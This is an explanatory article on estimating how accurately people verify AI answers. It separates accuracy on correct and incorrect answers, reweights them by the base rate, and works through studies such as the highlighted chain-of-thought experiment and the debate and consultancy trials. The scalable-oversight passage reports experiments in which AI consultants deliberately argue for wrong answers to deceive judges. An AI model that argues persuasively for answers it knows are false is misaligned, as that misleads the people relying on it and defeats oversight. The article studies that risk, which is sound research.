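# Estimating how accurately people verify AI answers when accuracy on correct and incorrect answers is measured separately

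## What is measured and what is to be estimated

In research on how people use AI systems, verification means judging whether a model's answer is correct. A person reads a question and a large language model's answer, often with the model's reasoning or sources, and then accepts or rejects the answer. The task arises wherever people take answers from a model that they could not easily have produced themselves. Researchers need questions with known answers so that they can label each model answer as correct or incorrect. They then score the human judgments against these ground-truth labels.

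A study measures how accurately its participants judged the answers they saw. Readers usually want to know how accurately people would judge a larger collection of answers, such as everything a model produces on a benchmark or a month of its replies at a clinic. That collection, with its actual mix of correct and incorrect answers, is the target dataset. It often contains a far larger share of correct answers than the study did. If people are better at recognising correct answers than at catching incorrect ones, or the reverse, the study's average accuracy can differ from accuracy on the target dataset by ten or twenty percentage points. If the study measured the two accuracies separately, we can correct for this by weighting each one by the share of the target dataset it applies to.

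### Four outcomes and two accuracies

Each answer is either correct or incorrect, and the person either accepts it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The names in parentheses come from binary classification.

| | The answer is correct | The answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Right judgment (true positive) | Wrong judgment: an error gets through (false positive) |
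| **The person rejects it** | Wrong judgment: a good answer goes to waste (false negative) | Right judgment (true negative) |

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) sets the task up in the same way. One binary variable records whether the answer is correct, another records whether the rater believes it is correct, and a judgment counts as right when the two match. Neither variable can record "not sure", so a study needs a rule for undecided cases, and that rule affects the results. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a protocol in which a review that runs out of rounds without a verdict ends in rejection. Such a default rejects some additional wrong answers, but also some additional right ones.

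Accuracy on correct answers, H_c, is the share of correct answers that people accept. Accuracy on incorrect answers, H_i, is the share of incorrect answers that people reject. Each is calculated from a single column of the table, so adding more incorrect answers of the same kind to a study makes the estimate of H_i more precise but does not by itself raise or lower H_i or change H_c. H_c = 0.85 means that people accept 85% of the correct answers, not that 85% of the answers they accept are correct. The share of accepted answers that are correct is calculated from a row of the table, so it depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers in the study.

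Medicine has long used the same two measures to describe diagnostic tests. If a correct answer is treated as the disease and acceptance as a positive test result, H_c is the test's sensitivity and H_i its specificity. Someone who thinks of verification as a search for errors would instead treat the error as the disease and rejection as the positive result, and would call H_i the sensitivity. The arithmetic is the same, but it is worth checking which convention a paper follows. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI judges, explains that the pair is appealing because both measures are conditional, so the proportions of the two classes do not affect them. The paper also recommends Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For verification, J is the rate at which people accept correct answers minus the rate at which they accept incorrect ones. When J is zero,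 a person's acceptance gives no information about whether the answer is right.

Computer scientists make a similar distinction for interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. They treat completeness (the verifier accepts true claims) separately from soundness (the verifier does not accept false ones). Zhang and colleagues apply this to a person reviewing a model's claim. They certify a review if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. In the terms used here, H_i is then at least 1 − δ and H_c at least 1 − γ. Their soundness bound is stronger than a measured H_i because it covers each false claim, whatever the model argues, while a measured H_i is an average over the wrong answers a study happened to use.

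*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows why the two should be measured separately. In the experiment, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the model's answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they saw no support. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer 34.8% of the time if they thought a citation supported the model's (23 decisions), and 92.0% of the time if they saw no support (25 decisions). These rates are narrower than H_c and H_i because they leave out cases where the physician's first answer already agreed with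 the model's. Still, apparent support helped physicians when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and in a single average these effects would offset each other.

### From two accuracies to one

The estimate also requires m, the share of answers in the target dataset that are correct. This is the base rate, which corresponds to the prevalence of a disease in medical testing. Together, H_c, H_i and m determine the overall verification accuracy, P, which is the share of all answers in the target dataset that people would judge correctly.

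Suppose the target dataset holds 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct (m = 0.9), and that H_c = 0.85 and H_i = 0.60. People accept 0.85 × 900 = 765 of the correct answers and wrongly reject the other 135. They reject 0.60 × 100 = 60 of the incorrect answers and wrongly accept the other 40. They therefore judge 765 + 60 = 825 answers correctly, an overall verification accuracy of 82.5%.

The same steps in symbols use the law of total probability, which splits the chance of an event across cases that cannot overlap and together cover everything. Here the cases are that the answer is correct and that it is incorrect:

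Pr(right judgment) = Pr(correct) × Pr(right judgment | correct) + Pr(incorrect) × Pr(right judgment | incorrect)

The vertical bar reads "given that the answer is". For a correct answer the right judgment is to accept, which happens at the rate H_c; for an incorrect one it is to reject, at the rate H_i. Substituting gives

P = m × H_c + (1 − m) × H_i

*HoT* (2025), a study of whether highlighted facts help people check a model's reasoning, uses this formula with M_c in place of m.

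The formula is an identity and requires no assumptions as long as all three quantities describe the same set of answers and the same people. Reweighting means taking H_c and H_i from a study and m from somewhere else. This requires assumptions, so the result is an estimate.

The figure that a study can report without any reweighting is its pooled average, the share of all its judgments that were right. Say participants made n_c judgments on correct answers and n_i on incorrect ones. They got n_c × H_c + n_i × H_i of them right. Dividing by the total number of judgments, and writing s for n_c / (n_c + n_i), gives

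pooled average = s × H_c + (1 − s) × H_i

This is the formula for P with the study's mix in the place of the target's. (Strictly, s counts judgments and m counts answers, so an answer that many participants judged weighs more in the pooled average.) Subtracting one line from the other shows how far apart they are:

P − pooled average = (m − s) × (H_c − H_i)

In the example, a study with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers would have a pooled average of 72.5%, which is ten points (0.4 × 0.25) too low for the target dataset. The pooled average is right for the target dataset only if the study has the same proportion of correct answers as the target dataset, or if people are equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers.

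Balanced accuracy is the average of H_c and H_i, again 72.5% in the example. It equals the pooled average whenever a study splits its judgments evenly, which may be why the two are easy to confuse, but it describes how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever the mix. Zhu and colleagues use equal weights in their measure for this reason. (They also split each half by whether the rater reaches the right verdict without seeing the model's justification, so their average runs over four groups.) They point out that a rater could score 90% without checking anything, just by accepting all the answers of a model that gets nine questions in ten right. Accepting everything gives H_c = 1 and H_i = 0, so overall accuracy equals m but balanced accuracy is only 50%. The rater's 90% is also higher than the 82.5% overall accuracy of the careful people in the example. Both overall accuracies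 are calculated correctly, but P can be misinterpreted.

### Why studies show so many wrong answers

Drawing answers at random from the target dataset and averaging all the judgments estimates P directly, but it yields few judgments on incorrect answers when errors are scarce. With m = 0.9, a study that collects 200 judgments this way gets about 20 on incorrect answers, and each of those moves the measured H_i by five percentage points. Such a study could easily fail to detect that a tool made people noticeably better at catching errors. Getting 100 judgments on incorrect answers would take about 1,000 judgments in total with random sampling, but only 200 if half the answers shown are incorrect.

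In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) make the same point in statistical terms. They write that when a model argues at random for the correct or the incorrect answer, an experiment has equal power (the probability of detecting a real effect) in both kinds of case. They were describing a line of experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

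The design goes back to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. In debate, two experts who had read the story argued for opposite answers. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single expert argued for one answer and the judge decided whether to believe it. A debate always has one right side and one wrong side, so the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer exactly half the time to keep the comparison fair. They noted that a model trained in the ordinary way might be right more often than that, but they also wanted to test a worst case that included deliberate deception. Judges reached 84% accuracy with human debaters and 74% with human consultants.

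*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) ran consultancy for both the correct and the incorrect answer and defined judge accuracy as the unweighted average of the accuracies in the two cases. Its consultancy figure is therefore a balanced accuracy.

The split between correct and incorrect AI answers can greatly change overall accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a final accuracy of 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions on factual claims about COVID-19. Its breakdown by session implies that the AI consultant was right in 218 sessions, and judges ended on the right answer in 183 of those, so H_c is 83.9%. The consultant was wrong in the other 230, and judges ended on the right answer in only 86 of those, so H_i is 37.4%. Together, these make 269 right judgments out of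 448, or 60.0%. If the consultant had been right nine times in ten and both accuracies had stayed the same, the formula would give 79.3%, even though judges would be no better at spotting false arguments.

Reweighting can also lower the estimate of people's accuracy. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at lying. The judges' overall accuracy was 80%, but the formula gives about 75% at m = 0.9.

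Some researchers have moved away from the even split. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who used language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, suspected that the 50/50 chance of a wrong argument made consultancy too easy to beat. They added an open version in which the consultant picks its own side, so that the mix follows the model's real accuracy. Recchia and colleagues also let the model give its own answer, partly because random assignment cannot show what happens when people know that the model is usually right. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a model that was right 75% of the time. Showing participants arguments for both answers brought no overall advantage, but it improved their accuracy where the model was wrong. Even a study that samples the natural mix therefore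 has reason to report H_c and H_i separately.

### Conditions for carrying the result over

Reweighting gives the overall verification accuracy for a target dataset if the following hold:

- The value of m is the real share of correct answers in that dataset, for the model whose answers people would be checking.
- The study's correct answers are as easy to recognise as the target's correct answers, and its incorrect answers as easy to catch as the target's incorrect ones.
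- People accept and reject each kind of answer at the same rates under the target's mix as they did under the study's.
- The participants, their time limits and the material on their screens match those of the people who would do the checking.
- The ground-truth labels are right, both in the study and in the data behind m.

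## Combining the two accuracies, with a worked example

### A study of highlighted reasoning

A language model using chain of thought writes out its reasoning step by step before answering. Checking that text is slow because the reader has to keep going back to the question to see where each number or name came from. *HoT* proposes highlighted chain of thought, in which the model first repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. An interface turns the tags into colours, so the reader can match a phrase in the answer to its source in the question.

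Most of the paper is about whether the tags make models more accurate, but one experiment tests whether the coloured highlights help people verify answers. The researchers took 30 correct and 30 incorrect highlighted answers from each of two benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic (school arithmetic problems with altered numbers) and DROP (questions about a passage that require counting or calculation). They then deleted the tags from the same 120 answers to make a plain set. Since the wording is identical, any difference in how people judged the two sets comes from the highlights, not from the quality of the reasoning.

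The researchers randomly assigned 63 undergraduate and graduate students to see either only highlighted answers or only plain ones. Each student judged 10 answers as correct or incorrect, after seeing an example and doing two trivial practice questions. Students had two minutes per question and had to rely on the reasoning on the screen, without outside sources or scratch paper. Some had clicked through their last questions at random, so the researchers discarded any judgment made in under five seconds. They counted a timeout as a rejection, reasoning that someone who cannot confirm an answer in time has little confidence in it.

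| | Accuracy on correct answers (H_c) | Accuracy on incorrect answers (H_i) | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 84.48% | 54.83% | 47.26 seconds |
| Plain | 78.82% | 72.21% | 62.38 seconds |

With highlights, people were about 24% faster, 5.66 percentage points more accurate on correct answers, and 17.38 points less accurate on incorrect ones. Both accuracy changes happened because people accepted more answers. They accepted 84% of the correct answers instead of 79%, and 45% of the incorrect answers instead of 28%. All four accuracies carry sampling error, and the decimals are included only so that the arithmetic can be followed.

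The paper's examples of wrongly accepted answers suggest why. In one arithmetic problem, fog takes 241 minutes to cover every 5 miles of a city 85 miles across. The model set up the calculation correctly but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. A highlight on the 241 shows where the number came from but doesn't help a reader check the multiplication. In a DROP question about a football match, a kicker scored three field goals in the fourth quarter. The model left the third one untagged and answered "two", so a reader who followed the colours could easily miss the only phrase that showed the mistake.

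The timeout rule may explain part of the pattern. Counting timeouts as rejections, rather than excluding them, lowers H_c and raises H_i. The plain group was slower on average, so it probably ran out of time more often, which would shift its two accuracies in the directions the table shows.

### The same four numbers at two mixes

Suppose first that half the answers in the target dataset are correct, as in the study's own pool. The overall verification accuracy is then:

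- Highlighted: 0.5 × 84.48 + 0.5 × 54.83 = 42.2 + 27.4 = 69.7%
- Plain: 0.5 × 78.82 + 0.5 × 72.21 = 39.4 + 36.1 = 75.5%

Highlights lose by 5.9 points (differences here come from unrounded figures). Now suppose that nine answers in ten are correct:

- Highlighted: 0.9 × 84.48 + 0.1 × 54.83 = 76.0 + 5.5 = 81.5%
- Plain: 0.9 × 78.82 + 0.1 × 72.21 = 70.9 + 7.2 = 78.2%

Overall accuracy is now 3.4 points higher with highlights, although both calculations use the same participant judgments. Among 1,000 answers of which 900 are correct, highlights add about 51 right judgments on the correct answers and remove about 17 on the incorrect ones. With 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, they add about 28 and remove about 87.

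The researchers knew this and chose not to report an average. They explain that language models are right more often than wrong, so the real ratio of correct to incorrect answers is far from even, and an average that assumes an even split could mislead. The argument is sound, although a sceptic might point out that their own method loses on the average they left out. The paper reports both accuracies for both methods, so anyone can calculate that average.

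That average is the balanced accuracy, and its fall from 75.5% to 69.7% means that people with highlights were worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Youden's J also fell, from 0.51 to 0.39. The gain at m = 0.9 therefore comes from a greater readiness to accept answers rather than from better judgment. Accepting more answers raises overall accuracy when most of them are correct.

### The break-even share

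Somewhere between an even split and nine in ten, the two methods must tie. To find that point for any two methods A and B, write g for A's advantage on correct answers and l for its disadvantage on incorrect ones:

g = H_c(A) − H_c(B)

l = H_i(B) − H_i(A)

Subtracting B's overall accuracy from A's gives

P(A) − P(B) = m × g − (1 − m) × l

The first term is what A gains on the correct answers and the second is what it loses on the incorrect ones. They cancel when m × g = (1 − m) × l. Solving for m gives the break-even share of correct answers:

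m* = l / (l + g)

For the highlighting study, g is 5.66 and l is 17.38, so m* = 17.38 / (17.38 + 5.66), or about 75.4%. At that share, both methods have an overall verification accuracy of 77.2%. Overall accuracy is higher with highlights if the target dataset has a larger share of correct answers, and higher with plain text if it has a smaller share. Highlights lower accuracy on incorrect answers by about three times as much as they raise it on correct ones (17.38 / 5.66 = 3.07), so the dataset needs slightly more than three correct answers for every incorrect one for the two effects to balance.

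A graph makes this visible. Put m on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and overall verification accuracy on the vertical axis. Rearranging the formula for P as

P = H_i + m × (H_c − H_i)

shows that each method is a straight line. It starts at H_i on the left, where every answer is incorrect, and ends at H_c on the right, where every answer is correct. The highlighted line climbs steeply from 54.83% to 84.48%. The plain line starts much higher, at 72.21%, and rises only to 78.82%. They cross at 75.4%.

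| Share of correct answers (m) | Highlighted | Plain | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.7% | 75.5% | −5.9 |
| 60% | 72.6% | 76.2% | −3.6 |
| 70% | 75.6% | 76.8% | −1.3 |
| 80% | 78.6% | 77.5% | +1.1 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 78.2% | +3.4 |
| 95% | 83.0% | 78.5% | +4.5 |

How quickly each figure changes matters as much as where the two cross. Going from an even split to nine in ten changes the plain figure by only 2.6 points, because people without highlights were almost equally accurate on both kinds of answer, but it changes the highlighted figure by 11.9 points. The pooled averages alone would therefore give a fair idea of how accurately people verify plain answers in practice, but a badly wrong one for highlighted answers.

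Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, draw the same kind of line for machine classifiers, with error rate in place of accuracy. In their example, a one-rule classifier and a decision tree sort Japanese credit applications, and the two lines cross where 44.5% of the applications are positive. The one-rule classifier has the lower error rate above that share, and the decision tree has the lower one below it. The dataset itself has 44.5% positives, so testing on it alone would show a tie and hide this difference. Drummond and Holte stress that classifiers should be compared at the share of positives expected in use, because the share in a test set can be artificial. One well-known DNA dataset, for example, has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although the ratio in real sequences is closer to 1 to 20.

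*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, by Provost and Fawcett, finds the same tie using an ROC plot, a graph familiar from medical testing. For verification, each method is a point on the plot, with the rate at which people accept incorrect answers on the horizontal axis and the rate at which they accept correct ones on the vertical axis. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, two methods tie when the slope of the line between their points equals the ratio of incorrect to correct answers. Here the slope is 5.66 / 17.38, or 0.33, so the methods again tie at roughly one incorrect answer for every three correct ones.

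Reweighting reverses the order of two methods when the break-even share of correct answers lies between the study's share and the target dataset's. In the highlighting study, the break-even share is 75.4%, which lies between the study's 50% and the target's 90%. If the target dataset had been 70% correct, reweighting would have narrowed the gap between the methods without changing their order.

Some pairs of methods have no break-even share. If people are more accurate with A than with B on both correct and incorrect answers, A's line is above B's at every share, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two accuracies and both are higher for A. For such a pair, the formula for m* gives a value below 0 or above 1, which no dataset can have, or divides by zero if the lines are parallel. Both papers on classifiers call this dominance, and Provost and Fawcett argue that without it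 nobody can call one classifier better outright. In a verification study, it therefore makes sense to compare the two rows of accuracies before doing any arithmetic. If one method has the higher accuracy in both columns, m affects the size of its lead but not which method is ahead.

### Checking against the published estimates

*HoT* takes the calculation much further than two values of m. Testing people on all 17 of the benchmarks in question was not feasible, so an appendix estimates what their accuracy would have been, using the formula for P with a model's measured accuracy on each benchmark as the share of correct answers. The researchers did this for five models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which makes 85 comparisons between highlighted and plain answers. Highlights come out ahead in 78 of them. The average gain is 3.33 points, which is the distance between the two lines at a share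 of correct answers of about 90%. (It is an average of three group averages: 4.23 points for arithmetic, 2.63 for reading comprehension and 3.14 for logical reasoning. Giving each benchmark equal weight would make it 3.44.)

All 85 comparisons reuse the four human accuracies from the one experiment and differ only in how often the model was right, so they are not separate findings about people. The break-even share should therefore predict where highlights lose, and all seven losses do fall on the two benchmarks where the models did worst.

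The first is SpartQA, which asks about the positions of objects described in a text. With highlighted reasoning, the five models answered between 59.2% and 72.3% of its questions correctly. These figures are all below 75.4%, so estimated verification accuracy is lower with highlights than without for every model, by 0.5 to 3.3 points and by 2.2 on average. For instance, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 59.16% of the questions correctly, so the estimate with highlights is 0.5916 × 84.48 + 0.4084 × 54.83, or 72.4%, compared with 75.3% without them.

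The average gain is 0.58 points on causal judgement, a set of questions about whether a typical person would say that one event caused another. Four of the five models were right between 71.1% and 75.4% of the time with highlighted reasoning, close to the break-even share, and their differences range from −0.85 to +0.20 points. GPT-4o was right 89.3% of the time and had a gain of 4.25 points. Without GPT-4o, the average would be a loss of about a third of a point.

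One of those four results, for Llama 3.1 405B, seems to break the rule. The model was right 74.3% of the time with highlights, just below break-even, yet highlights raise the estimated accuracy by 0.20 points. This happens because the appendix uses a separate share of correct answers for each method, and the model was right only 67.9% of the time with ordinary chain of thought. If both estimates used 74.3%, highlights would lower the estimated accuracy by about a quarter of a point.

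The average gain also depends on which benchmarks go into it. The same paper reports the models' own accuracy on five harder benchmarks outside the 17. On one of these, GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, no model got more than 43.4% right with highlighted reasoning. At 43.4%, the two lines put verification accuracy about seven points lower with highlights than without them. That estimate deserves little trust, because students' accuracy in judging school arithmetic may not predict how accurately anyone would judge graduate physics. But it shows that the 3.33-point average gain in verification accuracy comes from benchmarks on which these models mostly scored well.

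### An earlier split, by whether the explanation was right

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had already separated people's accuracy by whether the AI was right. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half true and half false. The claims came from a collection written to fool readers. Sixteen people saw the claims alone. The other four groups of 16 each got a different kind of help: ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, a ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict, two ChatGPT explanations arguing opposite sides, or the passages together with the single explanation.

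| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

For the people who saw the single explanation, these two columns are H_c and H_i. They judged the claims rather than ChatGPT's answers, but since each claim is either true or false, a person is right exactly when they agree with a correct verdict or disagree with an incorrect one. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the 200 claims. The formula gives 0.78 × 87 + 0.22 × 35 = 75.6%, close to the 74% that Si and colleagues report for the group. Some of the difference may come from rounding, and some from which claims people saw, since each person saw only 20 of the 200.

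The researchers balanced true and false claims but left the mix of right and wrong explanations as ChatGPT produced it, so their pooled average already describes how people would do with that version of ChatGPT on similar claims. Reweighting can estimate how people would do with a different model. Without the Wikipedia passages in its prompt, for example, ChatGPT was right on only 59.5% of the claims. If people had treated those explanations the way they treated the ones written with the passages, they would have judged 65.9% of the claims correctly. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would have judged 84.4% correctly.

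The row for passages needs more care because the people in it never saw ChatGPT's explanations. They were 79% accurate on claims ChatGPT got right and 54% accurate on claims it got wrong. A more accurate model would move claims from the second group to the first without changing what these people saw, so their overall accuracy would stay at 73%. Explanations would therefore beat passages once the model was accurate enough for the explanation line to pass 73%, which happens at (73 − 35) / (87 − 35), or about 73%. Putting all four accuracies into the break-even formula gives 70%, which is where the two kinds of help would tie if the model stayed the same but the collection had more or fewer claims of the sort ChatGPT gets right.

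Half the claims in the study were true, but a fact-checker might see mostly false ones. Readers can't adjust for that difference, because they would need people's accuracy on true claims and on false claims separately. Splitting accuracy by whether the AI's explanation was right doesn't provide those figures, since a right explanation may confirm a true claim or refute a false one. In studies of this kind, adjusting for the mix of true and false claims takes one pair of accuracies, and adjusting for the mix of right and wrong AI verdicts takes another.

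In both columns of the table, people with passages were more accurate than people with the claim alone, so on these figures passages help whatever the mix of right and wrong explanations. People with both passages and the explanation were as accurate as people with the explanation alone where the explanation was right, and eight points more accurate where it was wrong. But the eight-point difference was not statistically significant, and people with both took 2.7 minutes per claim instead of 1.0.

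### When only the pooled average is available

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) follows up the highlighting study and shares an author with it. It compares plain chain of thought with three interactive displays, including one that shows the reasoning as a graph. Each of 125 students judged ten solutions to school arithmetic problems. One solution was correct and the other nine each contained a different type of error. Accuracy was 73.5% with plain text and 85.6% with the graph.

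These are pooled averages at a share of correct answers of 10%. For plain text,

73.5 = 0.1 × H_c + 0.9 × H_i

This is one equation with two unknowns. Since H_c must lie between 0 and 100%, H_i for plain text must lie between 70.6% and 81.7%. The same reasoning puts H_i for the graph between 84.0% and 95.1%, so the graph helped these students catch errors, whatever their accuracy on the correct solutions. The two averages barely constrain that accuracy. For a dataset in which nine answers in ten are correct, the formula gives an overall plain-text accuracy of 70% if students accepted 70% of the correct solutions, and 93% if they accepted 95%.

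Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. Matching the nine incorrect solutions with nine correct ones would have meant 18 questions per person, and they expected fatigue to spoil the data. The choice is defensible for finding out which display best exposes errors. But a display that just made people suspicious would also do well, and a student who rejected all ten solutions would score 90%, more than the average score with the graph.

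The paper's appendix partly makes up for this by charting accuracy for each of the nine error types. Every student saw each type once, so the average of the nine is H_i, and subtraction then gives H_c. This estimate of H_c would be fragile, because it rests on about 31 judgments of correct solutions per display, and a one-point error in H_i would shift it by nine points.

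## Choosing the share of correct answers

H_c and H_i come from an experiment with people, but the share of correct answers, m, usually comes from a benchmark score, a check of some of the model's answers, or a guess. The formula works with any value of m between 0 and 1, so readers can't detect a poor choice from the calculation alone.

### Which share fits which question

For an estimate of how accurately people would check one model's answers to one benchmark, m is that model's accuracy on the benchmark, measured with the same prompt and settings that will produce the answers people see. For one model across several benchmarks, m is the share of correct answers in all of them together, so a benchmark with 2,000 questions counts ten times as much as one with 200. Weighting the benchmarks equally would give the model's average score per benchmark instead of the share of all its answers that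 are correct.

No benchmark has the same mix of questions as real use, such as a month of replies at a clinic, so someone has to draw a random sample of the real replies and find out which are correct. The sample should come from the replies that people would check. If staff check only the replies the model marks as uncertain, m is the share of correct answers among those, which is probably lower than the share among all replies.

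A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for m. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to give the probability that each of their answers was right. On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 percentage points.

Confidence can still make a direct check more efficient. Choi and colleagues sorted answers into bands by stated confidence, checked a random sample from each band, and weighted each band's accuracy by its share of all answers. This works even if the stated confidence is badly calibrated. They simulated such checks on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, where the model's true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 2.5 points if each sample was proportional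 to the band's size and 4.6 points if every band got the same number, because the equal split used too many checks on bands with few answers.

### Old models, easier datasets and a range of values

Each value of m applies to one model on one dataset. On the same MMLU-Pro questions, Choi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 40.8% for GPT-5.4 nano, 63.5% for Qwen3.5-35B, 80.5% for GPT-5.5 and 87.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. If people checked these models' correct and incorrect answers as accurately as people did in the highlighting study, highlights would lower overall verification accuracy by 8.0 points for GPT-5.4 nano and raise it by 2.7 points for Claude Sonnet 5. Changing the dataset matters just as much, since no model got more than 63.5% right on MMMU-Pro.

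An error in m shifts P by that error times (H_c − H_i), the slope of the method's line. Using an old model's score that is ten points too low makes the estimate for highlighted answers 3.0 points too low, but the estimate for plain answers only 0.7 points too low. Using a score from an easier dataset makes both estimates too high. (A better model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch, which would change H_i as well.)

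When m is uncertain, publishing the whole line of P against m is safer than publishing a single point on it. Provost and Fawcett argue more generally that comparing classifiers at one assumed mix of classes is unreliable, because people often know the target's mix only approximately. With the line, readers can find P for their own value of m, and can do so again when the next model comes out.

It also helps to mark the range of plausible values of m. Suppose m is between 70% and 85%. The highlighting study's break-even share of 75.4% lies inside that range, so we can't tell which display gives higher overall accuracy. If m is instead between 80% and 95%, highlights give higher overall accuracy at every value in that range.

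### Separating better checking from better answers

Some methods, such as highlighted chain of thought, change both how people judge answers and how often the answers are right. On AQUA, a set of algebra word problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 81.42% correctly with ordinary chain of thought and 96.06% with the highlighted version. *HoT* uses each method's own score as m and reports that estimated verification accuracy rises from 77.57% to 83.33%. The formula gives 77.59% and 83.31%, a gain of 5.7 points.

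Much of that gain has nothing to do with people checking better. To see how much, calculate P for each display at both values of m:

| | m = 81.42% | m = 96.06% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.6% | 78.6% |
| Highlighted | 79.0% | 83.3% |

With the share of correct answers, m, held at 81.42%, highlights raise accuracy by only 1.4 points. The other 4.3 points come from having more correct answers to judge, since people with highlights are much more accurate on correct answers than on incorrect ones.

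Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates. One country's overall rate may be higher because its death rates are higher at every age, or because more of its people are old. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* describes Kitagawa's method, which splits the difference between two groups' overall rates into a part due to the rates within each subgroup and a part due to the groups' composition. Here the subgroup rates are H_c and H_i, and the composition is m.

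Let A be the new method and B the old one, with shares of correct answers m_A and m_B. As before, g is A's advantage on correct answers and l its disadvantage on incorrect ones. Then

P(A) − P(B) = [m_B × g − (1 − m_B) × l] + (m_A − m_B) × [H_c(A) − H_i(A)]

The first bracket is the checking effect, which is how much P changes if people switch to A while the share of correct answers stays at B's level. The remaining term is the effect of the change in m. For AQUA, the checking effect is 0.8142 × 5.66 − 0.1858 × 17.38 = 1.38 points, and the effect of the change in m is 0.1464 × 29.65 = 4.34 points.

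The split depends on which value of m stays fixed. With m held at 96.06%, checking accounts for 4.8 points and the higher share of correct answers for only 1.0. The two choices of m give results that differ by 3.4 points, which is (m_A − m_B) × (g + l). This difference is an interaction, because highlights help more when more answers are correct, and the answers shown with highlights are also correct more often. Kitagawa's three-part version lists the interaction separately, with 1.4 points for checking, 1.0 for the share of correct answers and 3.4 for the interaction. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* sets out another version, which uses the averages of the two groups and leaves no remainder. It assigns 3.1 points to checking and 2.7 to the share of correct answers.

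Which version to use depends on the decision. If someone could add colours to existing plain answers without changing whether they are right, the gain is 1.4 points. If a developer already prompts the model to produce tags and is deciding whether to show them, m is 96.06% either way and the gain is 4.8 points. The experiment with people closely matches the second decision, because its plain answers were highlighted answers with the tags removed.

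The total change and the checking effect can even have opposite signs. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps of reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 69.30% to 84.37% with highlighted reasoning, and *HoT* reports a gain of 3.09 points in estimated verification accuracy. With m held at 69.30%, which is below the break-even share, highlights lower P by 1.4 points. The additional correct answers add 4.5 points, which more than offsets that loss.

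Part of an increase in m may also come from a drop in failures that are easy to spot. *HoT* reports that ordinary chain of thought produced no answer in 7.7% of AQUA cases. If that rate applies to the 81.42% run and the benchmark counted those cases as wrong, they are among the incorrect answers that the estimate assumes people catch 72% of the time. But anyone can reject a missing answer. Treating all of them as caught raises the estimate for ordinary chain of thought from 77.6% to 79.7% and reduces the total gain from 5.7 points to 3.6.

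### Working out the share from how often people accept

Sometimes nobody has labelled the target dataset, but there is a record of how often people accepted its answers. Call this acceptance rate q. People accept correct answers at the rate H_c and incorrect ones at the rate 1 − H_i, so

q = m × H_c + (1 − m) × (1 − H_i)

Solving for m gives

m = (q − (1 − H_i)) / (H_c + H_i − 1)

Suppose people accepted 80% of the answers, with H_c = 0.85 and H_i = 0.60. Then m = (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.45, or about 0.89. As a check, if 889 of 1,000 answers are correct, people accept about 756 of those and about 44 of the 111 incorrect ones, 800 in total. Using the acceptance rate q as the share of correct answers would have put m nine points too low. At these accuracies, q is too low whenever m is above 73%, because people then wrongly reject more answers than they wrongly accept, and too high whenever m is below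 73%.

Overall verification accuracy follows from the same quantities, because P differs from q only in how it counts the incorrect answers:

P = q + (1 − m) × (2 × H_i − 1)

In the example this is 0.80 + 0.111 × 0.20, or 82.2%. If people judge half of the incorrect answers correctly, the last bracket is zero and P equals the acceptance rate, whatever m is.

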